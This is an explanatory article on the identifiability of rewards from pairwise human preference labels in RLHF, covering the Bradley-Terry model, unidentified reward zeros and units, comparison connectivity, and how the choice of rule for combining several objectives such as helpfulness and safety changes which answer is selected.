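# What Pairwise Human Preference Feedback Can Identify When There Are Several Objectives

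## Pairwise labels, objectives and identifiability

Pairwise preference feedback is a way to learn what people want from an AI system by asking them to choose the better of two outputs. Developers of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, collect many such choices, fit a numerical score called the reward to them, and then adjust the model so that its outputs receive higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotator is whoever compares the outputs, usually a person but sometimes another AI model.

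An annotator may prefer one answer to another because it is more helpful, safer or better written, but gives only a single overall judgment. How much we can learn about each quality from these judgments is a question of identifiability, the statistical term for what could be learned from unlimited data.

### From labels to a reward

A pairwise label records which of two outputs an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbots. The prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The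 label alone does not show which of these differences influenced the choice.

Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or politeness also rarely have one correct version for a model to copy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people also find comparing easier than scoring, and that comparisons were just as useful as scores for learning what people want.

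Turning labels into a reward takes an assumption about how choices depend on it. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward of output *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that an annotator prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The annotator picks an output with probability 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 27% if it is lower by 1. The annotator becomes more likely to pick the output with the higher reward as the difference grows, but does not always pick it. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same number to both rewards does not change the probability.

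The reward model is often a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the reward differences make the collected labels as probable as possible. If annotators preferred one answer to another in 73% of many comparisons, the best-fitting difference for that pair is about 1. Developers then train the language model towards high-reward outputs, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behavior. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it also cannot resolve anything that the labels leave undetermined.

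### Origins

Pairwise comparison comes from psychology and taste tests. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples several times does not always give the same answer. He assumed that the impression an item makes varies around a typical value, and he used how often one item was chosen over another to measure how far apart the two lie.

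Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula at the end of the 1920s, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The formula uses a logistic curve, while the standard version of Thurstone's model uses a normal one, and in practice the two usually fit very similarly. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls coming to the subject through tests of taste and smell, which have no natural measuring scale and tire the senses if people must judge many samples at once.

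Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. One network learned a reward function from their choices, and a second was trained to maximize that reward. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. In separate experiments, a person could teach the system new behaviors, such as a backflip, in about an hour. RLHF was later central to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

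### Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

An objective is one quality by which people judge outputs, represented by its own numerical reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want electricity, irrigation water and flood protection. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee and Cho, 2026) names helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. These objectives trade off against one another, and different users want different trade-offs.

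The simplest way to combine objectives is a weighted sum. The annotator multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results into one overall reward. Commonly, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so each can be read as that objective's share of importance. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows this convention.

Suppose there are four answers to the same prompt. A does everything the user wants, including something dangerous. B helps halfway, C politely refuses, and D is fully helpful and safe.

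| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Overall reward with weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. D dominates A, B and C, but none of those three dominates another, because the safer answers among them are less helpful. The Pareto front is the set of available options that no other available option dominates. If all four answers are available, the front contains only D. If D is unavailable, the front contains A, B and C, and choosing among them requires a judgment about how much each objective matters.

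Weights cannot express every such judgment. Someone who gives helpfulness the weight *w* and safety the weight 1 − *w* values A at 2*w*, B at 1 and C at 2 − 2*w*. A then beats B when *w* is above one half, C beats B when *w* is below one half, and all three tie at exactly one half, so B is never the only best answer. No pair of weights reproduces the preferences of a person who picks B because they want a balanced answer for its own sake. Hayes and colleagues object to weighted sums partly for this reason, and partly because engineers end up guessing at trade-offs that other people should decide. Most research nevertheless assumes either a single objective or a weighted sum of several.

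Researchers can already train on several objectives at once. Lee and Cho train a single model, MAESTRO, to cover the trade-offs along the front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works directly from pairwise labels and user-specified weights, because naively merging conflicting preferences can make training unstable and produce poor trade-offs. Both methods start from objectives that have already been separated. A better training method does not settle whether the objectives can be recovered from labels that mix them.

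### Identification and estimation

Lewbel (2018) surveys how economists use the term "identification" in *The Identification Zoo* and separates it from estimation. Estimation means computing a quantity from the data at hand, and its errors shrink as data accumulate. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data, which for preference feedback means the same labels with the same frequencies. If two such explanations disagree about the quantity of interest, the data do not identify it, and collecting more of the same kind does not help. Lewbel therefore places identification logically before estimation.

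Whether pairwise labels identify a quantity always depends on assumptions as well as data. For example, labels that identify a reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model may not identify it without the model's assumption that preference probabilities follow a logistic curve.

Many uses of a reward function also don't require identifying it fully. Several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of this ambiguity is harmless for each use. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behavior, not knowing which one is true does no harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same allowance by defining a preference model as identifiable if unlimited labels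 suffice to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one in the behavior it produces.

### One set of labels, two explanations

Suppose a developer has a very large number of labels comparing answers A and B, with no record of who gave each label, and each answer wins half the time.

Perhaps the labels all come from one annotator who weighs helpfulness and safety equally. Both answers then have an overall reward of 1, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

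The labels may also come from two annotators who contribute equally many labels, one of whom cares only about helpfulness and the other only about safety. A is ahead by 1 for the helpfulness annotator and wins 73% of the time. A is behind by 1 for the safety annotator and wins 27% of the time. Averaged over both annotators, A again wins 50% of the time.

A against C comes out the same way (88% and 12% in the pool), and so does B against C. Pairwise labels on these three answers therefore cannot distinguish the balanced annotator from the divided pair. With a hundred labels, A's share of the wins can be estimated to within about ten percentage points, and with ten thousand to within about one, but both explanations still fit the more precise estimate.

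The two cases call for different decisions, though. The balanced annotator is equally content with A, B or C, so the developer can choose any of them. In the divided pair, A is worth 2 to one person and 0 to the other, and C is worth the reverse. A system that adapted its answers to the user would serve both people better, but it would gain nothing with the balanced annotator.

In this example, comparisons with D distinguish the balanced annotator from the divided pair, but pooled labels do not always make this possible. The balanced annotator prefers D to A and to B equally often, 73% of the time. The divided pair also prefers D to B 73% of the time, but prefers D to A only 69% of the time, because the helpfulness annotator sees no difference between D and A. Detecting that gap by the usual standards of a statistical test takes about two thousand labels each for D against A and D against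 B. It also requires assuming that an annotator's choices depend only on reward differences.

Thurstone saw the danger when he extended the law from one observer to a group, and called the extension safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way". Bradley and Terry's 1952 work contains a real example of such a split, which Bradley retells. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When the judges' results are pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near indifference. A chi-square test of whether the diets differ gives 1.07 on the pooled counts, far from significant, and 9.58 when each judge has separate scores, just past the usual 5% threshold. Thirty comparisons is a small sample, but Bradley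 attributes the effect to the judges' disagreement, which the analysis could detect only because the records showed which judge made each comparison.

### Forms of feedback

Developers can collect preferences in other ways than as anonymous labels on pairs, and the choice affects what the data can identify.

- Per-objective labels: the annotator compares two outputs with one named objective in mind, for instance which is safer, and may then compare them again on another. Consumer researchers have long collected such answers, and Bradley describes a 1969 model for them that allows a person's answers on different attributes to be correlated.
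- Overall labels from one annotator: the annotator has all objectives in mind and gives one verdict, without stating any weights.
- Overall labels from many annotators, with a record of who gave which: an analyst can compare one person's choices across many pairs with another's. Liu and colleagues stress that somebody must then also decide what to estimate, such as an average reward, one for each subgroup or one for each person.
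- Pooled labels: these also come from many annotators, but without that record. Statisticians can treat them as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, a kind of model that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe as "notoriously difficult to analyze".
- Three-way choices: the annotator picks the best of three outputs, or ranks all three.
- Repeats and abstentions: the same annotator judges the same pair more than once, or may decline to choose.
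- "Incomparable" answers: the annotator can answer that neither output is better and that they are not equal either, as someone torn between A and C might. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep such answers, as evidence of where the objectives conflict.

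## What comparisons on a single objective reveal

An annotator who compares answers on helpfulness alone gives per-objective labels, the simplest kind of pairwise feedback. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited labels of this kind determine the difference in helpfulness between two compared answers, but not how helpful either answer is. The unit of this difference depends on how consistently the annotator chooses.

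### Differences without levels

Suppose *y*₁ wins a share *p* of its comparisons with *y*₂ on prompt *x*. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so for any *p* between 0 and 1 exactly one reward difference fits:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Unlimited labels determine *p* and therefore the difference in reward between the two answers. Adding a number *c*(*x*), which can vary by prompt, to the reward of every answer to prompt *x* leaves that difference and all label probabilities unchanged. The old and new rewards are therefore observationally equivalent, so no answer's absolute score is identified.

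On helpfulness, the answers A, B, C and D from the earlier example have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 2. Subtracting 5 from each gives −3, −4, −5 and −3. With either set of rewards, A beats B 73% of the time, C 88% of the time and D half the time. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether A is a good answer or all four are bad.

Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by convention, setting one answer's reward to zero or making the rewards sum to zero, as Fang and colleagues describe. This makes the numbers unique but adds no information, so a reward of zero does not mean "acceptable". Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does not change which answer is best, but it can change whether a reward passes a fixed threshold.

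The same cancellation affects the parameters inside a reward model. Liu and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. A feature's weight can be learned from the labels only if the feature can differ between two answers to the same prompt. Prompt length, for example, is the same for both answers, so it cancels and the labels can't determine its weight.

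### Chains of comparisons

Annotators don't need to compare every pair. If they compare A with B and B with C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. Longer chains work the same way.

If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, however, no chain of comparisons links the two pairs. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the probability of any label, so even unlimited labels of these pairs cannot show whether A is more helpful than C. If we draw each answer as a point and connect any two that annotators have compared, the labels identify reward differences within each connected group of points but not between groups.

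Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt forms its own group, and ten thousand prompts leave ten thousand constants undetermined. We cannot tell from these labels whether a good answer to a tax question is more helpful than a good poem.

A reward model with the same parameters for all prompts can make scores comparable across prompts, but only by assumption. Suppose the reward is a fixed amount for each correct fact in an answer. Labels on one prompt are then enough to estimate that amount, and the model can score answers to any other prompt on the same scale. This assumes that a fact is worth the same on every prompt and that no prompt has its own baseline. A flexible neural network usually isn't restricted in this way. It can add a separate constant to the scores for each prompt without changing its fit to the labels, so its scores for answers to different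 prompts need not be comparable. It can still predict which of two new answers to a new prompt people will prefer, because both scores include the same constant.

With limited data, a connected set of comparisons does not always give a finite reward estimate. If D wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that the estimate is finite exactly when, however the answers are divided into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten one in the other. Developers can also obtain a finite estimate by penalizing large rewards, but the size of D's lead then depends partly on the penalty.

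### The unit of reward

The Bradley-Terry model also contains an assumption about the size of the noise. An equivalent description is that the annotator prefers *y*₁ whenever the reward difference exceeds a random error, drawn afresh for each comparison from a logistic distribution. If the spread of that distribution is *s*, the probability of preferring *y*₁ is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

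The usual formula sets *s* to 1. Doubling both the rewards and *s* leaves the fraction unchanged, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the differences are large and judged noisily or small and judged carefully. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ambiguity arises with any noise distribution, not just the logistic, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive number leaves the outcome of every comparison unchanged.

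| Comparison on helpfulness | Rewards 2, 1, 0, 2 and *s* = 1 | Rewards 4, 2, 0, 4 and *s* = 2 | Rewards 2, 1, 0, 2 and *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| A preferred to C | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| A preferred to D | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two columns of percentages are identical. The last column describes an annotator who sees the same differences in helpfulness as the annotator in the first column but is twice as noisy, perhaps from tiredness. A standard fit, which sets *s* to 1, gives this annotator rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, as if they saw only half as much difference between the answers. One unit of reward is the difference at which an annotator chooses the better answer 73% of the time, so it is a larger step in quality for a noisier annotator.

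Ratios of differences are the same in all three cases, with the gap between A and C twice the gap between A and B. The labels reveal these ratios only because annotators sometimes label the same pair differently. A noiseless annotator would prefer A to B and A to C every time, so the labels would give the order of the answers but not the relative size of the gaps.

A unit can come from a measured quantity rather than only from the noise. Song and colleagues work with comparisons in which such a quantity also affects which option wins. If it varies continuously and independently of the noise, analysts can set its effect to 1 and express everything else in its unit. For chatbots, the quantity might be the waiting time before an answer appears, if developers varied it at random, and helpfulness would then be measured in seconds of waiting.

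But the quantity must make some comparisons close. In a toy example from the same work, it always gives one side an advantage of between 2 and 5, while the noise never exceeds 1. The quantity therefore decides every comparison, and any difference in merit between 0 and 1 would produce the same results. If the quantity instead takes every value from −5 to 5, the difference in merit can be identified.

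### When the form of the noise is unknown

Suppose the analyst no longer assumes a logistic curve and knows only that some increasing curve, the same for every pair, turns reward differences into win probabilities. An answer that wins more often against a common rival still has the higher reward, and a higher win rate still means a larger reward gap, but the ratio of two gaps often cannot be recovered. For example, say one answer beats a second 73% of the time, the second beats a third 62% of the time, and the first beats the third 82% of the time. On a logistic curve, the gap between the first and second answers is twice the gap between the second and third. Another increasing curve fits the same percentages with a ratio of three.

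The noise may also differ from pair to pair, for example if annotators are more careful with medical questions than with jokes. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume only that a person chooses the option they prefer more than half the time. Their estimator picks the preference ordering that contradicts the fewest observed choices, without requiring the error rates. They prove that it converges to the person's true ordering as choices accumulate.

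The proof assumes that options vary continuously, as bundles of goods do, so that choices between similar options can stand in for repeated questions about the same pair. The sampled pairs must also cover the whole range of options, since preferences over options that are never offered could be anything. Exact indifference must be rare, and the set of candidate orderings must satisfy a technical condition that rules out misleading limits.

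An ordering contains much less information than a reward function. Helpfulness rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 2 order the four answers the same way as 100, 1, 0 and 100. Any transformation of the rewards that preserves the order fits the data equally well, so we can no longer tell from the data whether B is closer to A or to C.

Even an identified ordering can be hard to approach with finite data. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018), an earlier version of their work, considers a person who never makes mistakes. Knowing all of this person's choices over a sufficiently dense set of options would determine the whole ordering. Yet for any finite number of choices, some continuous ordering fits them all, and these orderings can be chosen so that they converge to indifference between all options as the data grow. The paper avoids this by admitting only orderings that respect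 a known direction of improvement, such as more of every good being better. Orderings that fit the data must then converge to the true one as the data grow. Chatbot answers rarely come with such an undisputed ranking, so reward modelers have to rely on other restrictions, mainly the structure of the network and the assumed noise.

An estimated reward function can be uninformative even when the estimated ordering is correct. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which the ordering is right at every stage, but the numbers chosen to represent it converge to the same value for all options. Fixing a suitable numerical scale prevents this. For example, the value of a bundle of goods can be defined as the amount *u* for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and one with *u* of every good. The unit then comes from the goods rather than from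 the noise in the choices. Under further conditions on the preferences, estimates of these values converge even when choices are noisy, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of goods grows. Halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many choices with two goods, and about a million times as many with ten.

All these results assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which may be false. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without an assumption about noise, a majority of choices for one option does not show that it has the higher average value. Suppose A's true value is 1 below B's. Noise raises A by 2 relative to B three times out of four, and lowers it by 6 the rest of the time. The noise averages zero, but A wins 75% of the comparisons. This could not happen if the noise were symmetric around zero, but the choices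 cannot show whether it is, because nobody observes the values behind them.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when the options feel further apart. In the example, the rare choices of B come from a felt difference of 7 and the common choices of A from a difference of 1, so the choices of B should be much faster. Under the criterion of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, A counts as the better option only if choices of B are not too fast compared with choices of A, and the limit is looser when A's majority is larger. The criterion therefore avoids the wrong conclusion here without assuming any shape for the noise. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the idea to reward modeling, using response times as a signal of preference strength. The signal is less clean for chatbot answers because long answers take longer to read, regardless of their quality.

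### What a fitted reward means when the model is wrong

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not it is true. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of assuming the model. However the labels were produced, unlimited data reveal how often each pair of answers is compared and how often each answer in the pair wins. A reward function adds an assumption about how those win rates are related.

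Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, then A must beat C with odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Circular preferences violate this rule, as do many non-circular ones.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, one of good answers and one of bad. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good source's probability of producing it and the bad source's. Conversely, any win rates that obey the model could have come from such a process. If a dataset's preferred answers are edited versions of its rejected ones, the two are not independent, which is a reason to doubt the model for that dataset.

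When the Bradley-Terry model is false, fitting it finds the reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. The gap between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compared them. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs annotators compared, and how often, as well as on people's preferences.

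Suppose annotators prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each 73% of the time. Even with these preferences fixed, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If most comparisons are between X and Y, the fit ranks X first, Z second and Y last, although people prefer Z to X. If most are between Y and Z, it ranks Y first.

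More data do not fix the problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on two synthetic datasets, one that obeyed Bradley-Terry and one that did not. The datasets were built so that the same reward function was the closest fit to both, and with about 131,000 comparisons, the networks came near that function in both cases. Their predicted win rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the dataset that violated Bradley-Terry, compared with 2.8 on the one that obeyed it.

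### Margins and connectivity

The same work also covers what makes a reward easy to learn when the Bradley-Terry model does hold. One factor is the margin, the true reward difference between two answers. A fitted reward orders a pair correctly if its error in that difference is smaller than the margin. In a synthetic test, the researchers kept the order of the answers but spaced their rewards evenly, so no two were very close. Networks then ordered more pairs correctly, especially when training data were scarce.

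The other factor is connectivity, which turns the yes-or-no question of whether chains link all the answers into a matter of degree. Let *f* and *g* be two candidate reward functions, and write Δ*f* for the difference that *f* assigns to a pair of answers. The connectivity of a dataset is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the answers of interest}}.$$

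When λ is small, two reward functions can nearly match on every comparison in the data and still differ widely on the answers that matter. If each answer has its own reward, λ is zero exactly when the comparisons do not connect all the answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that is proportional to 1/λ, so weakly connected answers may require far more labels.

In the synthetic experiments, connectivity fell when the rejected answers were nearly all very poor or nearly all very good. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing rejected answers to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

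They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, using a separate reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
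| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so their comparisons provide less information about the differences that matter on general prompts. SHP did better than both despite smaller margins. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, though it had the advantage of matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

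### Behavior over time

When annotators compare clips of behavior, such as a robot's movements, the standard model assumes that they prefer the clip whose steps have the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

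One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the only penalty in either clip is for the scrape. The second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

The difference affects what labels can identify. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. Adding 2 points to every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so labels based on sums do not change. But the robot now gains a point for every step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Adding a constant is harmless when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it can reverse the purpose of a task whose length depends on what the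 robot does.

Summed rewards can also fail when annotators make no errors. For example, a safe action might be worth 0, and a gamble might have equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. An annotator who judges outcomes by their rewards always prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The labels are therefore the same for both prizes, but the gamble is a good choice only if the prize is 11. If the labels were noisy, how often annotators preferred winning to playing safe would give information about the size of the prize.

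Third, comparisons can fail to identify the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If each clip contains a single step, labels based on summed rewards contain no information about the discount factor, though the best long-term behavior may depend on it.

Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret avoid all three problems. Given unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips, noisy or not, any reward function that fits the labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is because a clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each situation.

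The guarantee holds only if people judge regret. When workers recruited online compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to better behavior. But judging regret requires people to recognize good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar fields. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labeling interface can influence which they judge. A developer who wants to recover the right behavior therefore has reason to tell annotators which to judge.

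## Combining objectives that were compared separately

Annotators can compare the same two answers several times, once for each objective. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected labels this way for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies wins on helpfulness, and the refusal wins on harmlessness. Separating the questions also made annotators agree with one another more often, on 69% of helpfulness labels and 67% of safety labels, compared with 62% of overall labels. However, Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, estimates that separate labels cost two to three times as much as overall labels.

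Per-objective labels come with instructions that name the objectives, so the developer knows how many there are. But the labels don't determine each objective's zero, which can differ by prompt, or its unit. The developer must combine the objectives to pick an answer or train a model, and the result may depend on these unknown zeros and units.

### Unknown zeros

Paunova lists four common ways to combine rewards: a weighted sum, a safety gate that blocks answers below some threshold, a strict order of priority, and a product. A developer could also take the minimum, which judges each answer by the objective on which it does worst.

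In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have helpfulness rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and safety rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Adding 2 to every safety reward, or to every helpfulness reward, does not change the probability of any label. The table shows which answer each rule selects.

| Rule | Original rewards | 2 added to safety | 2 added to helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6 for helpfulness, 0.4 for safety) | A | A | A |
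| Safety first, helpfulness only to break ties | C | C | C |
| Minimum | B | A | C |
| Product | B | A | C |
| Most helpful answer with safety of at least 1 | B | A | B |

The weighted sum always selects the same answer. If *cₖ*(*x*) is the unknown constant for objective *k* on prompt *x*, then

$$\sum_k w_k\big(r_k(x,y)+c_k(x)\big)=\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)+\sum_k w_k c_k(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cannot affect which answer is best.

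The minimum, the product, the threshold and the ratio all fail this test. For example, if A, B and C have harm scores of 3, 2 and 1, A has the highest ratio of helpfulness to harm, but adding 2 to every helpfulness score gives C the highest. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to the unknown constant. Because the constant can vary by prompt, a threshold of 1 may be strict for medical questions and lax for chemistry questions.

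Strict priority for safety still works because it uses only the order of the answers on each objective. But helpfulness then matters only when two answers are equally safe. Fitted rewards almost never tie exactly, so in practice helpfulness almost never affects the choice.

### Unknown units

To combine rewards in a weighted sum, we need to know how their units compare, but not where each reward's zero is. Suppose safety labels are twice as noisy as helpfulness labels. A standard Bradley-Terry fit then halves the safety gaps, so A, B and C get safety rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

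| Answer | Helpfulness | True safety | Fitted safety | True weighted sum | Fitted weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Both sums give helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and safety a weight of 0.6, but C is best with the true rewards and A is best with the fitted ones. Equal weights on the fitted rewards are equivalent to weighting helpfulness twice as heavily as safety in the true rewards.

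If the labels on objective *k* have noise of size *sₖ*, a weight of *wₖ* on the fitted reward acts as a weight of *wₖ*/*sₖ* on the true one. A developer who knew the noise could correct this by multiplying each weight by *sₖ*. But the labels do not identify the noise, so per-objective labels alone cannot identify the trade-off, however many the developer collects.

Separate comparisons do identify the Pareto front of any set of options that annotators have compared, because whether one option dominates another depends only on the order within each objective. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses separate comparisons to find the Pareto front among language models. One of its baseline methods fits a Bradley-Terry model to each objective. Another uses Borda scores, which average a model's estimated chance of beating each of the others.

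Choosing a point on the front requires a comparison that trades one objective for another, such as an overall choice between A and C. If an annotator who judges by a weighted sum of the objectives is indifferent between A and C, a fitted helpfulness gap of 2 is worth as much to them as a fitted safety gap of 1. Their indifference determines the relative weights of the fitted rewards, whatever the noise.

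### Rescaling

Developers often put rewards on a common scale before adding them. *Multi-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, standardizes each reward separately within a group of sampled outputs, because a reward with a larger magnitude or variance would otherwise dominate the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes objectives for this reason.

Rescaling can improve training. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference reward for images with a checklist reward for matching the image's description. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Normalizing both before adding them raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

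Rescaling removes the arbitrary unit, since doubling a reward also doubles its spread. But the new unit depends on which outputs the developer sampled. Suppose the answers to a request for a cake recipe differ by 2 in helpfulness and by only 0.1 in safety. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes a gain of 0.1 in safety count as much as a gain of 2 in helpfulness. If the answers to a medical question differ by 2 on both objectives, the same procedure gives safety only a twentieth of the weight, relative to helpfulness, that it had for the cake recipe.

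*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the spread once, on outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, and then keeping the scale fixed so that the exchange rate doesn't drift during training. The exchange rate is still a convention, because nothing in the labels implies that one standard deviation of helpfulness is worth one of safety.

The choice of scale matters less to someone who wants the whole Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compares rescaling each reward by its known range with scoring each output relative to others in its batch, and the two methods produced similar fronts. We would expect this if the training covers many different weights, because changing a reward's unit changes which weights lead to a given point, but the point can still be reached.

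Rescaling to a minimum of zero can also make a non-linear rule seem better justified than it is. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, combines objectives with a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes a low score on any of them. It first rescales each objective within the sampled lists, then raises the lowest scores slightly above zero so that they don't make the product zero. Each objective's zero is therefore set by the lowest-scoring list in the sample, and adding a worse list can change the ranking of the others.

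### Safe and unsafe labels

Extra labels can supply a meaningful zero. In Safe RLHF, annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a "cost model" on the harmlessness comparisons together with these extra labels. A higher cost *C* means a more harmful answer, and the model assumes

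$$P(y \text{ is labeled unsafe}\mid x)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a comparison with an imaginary answer of cost zero, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An answer that annotators mark unsafe half the time has a cost of 0, and one they mark unsafe 88% of the time has a cost of 2. Adding a constant to every cost would now change the predicted labels, so unlimited data identify the level of the costs as well as the differences between them. Costs also become comparable across prompts if "safe" means the same for each.

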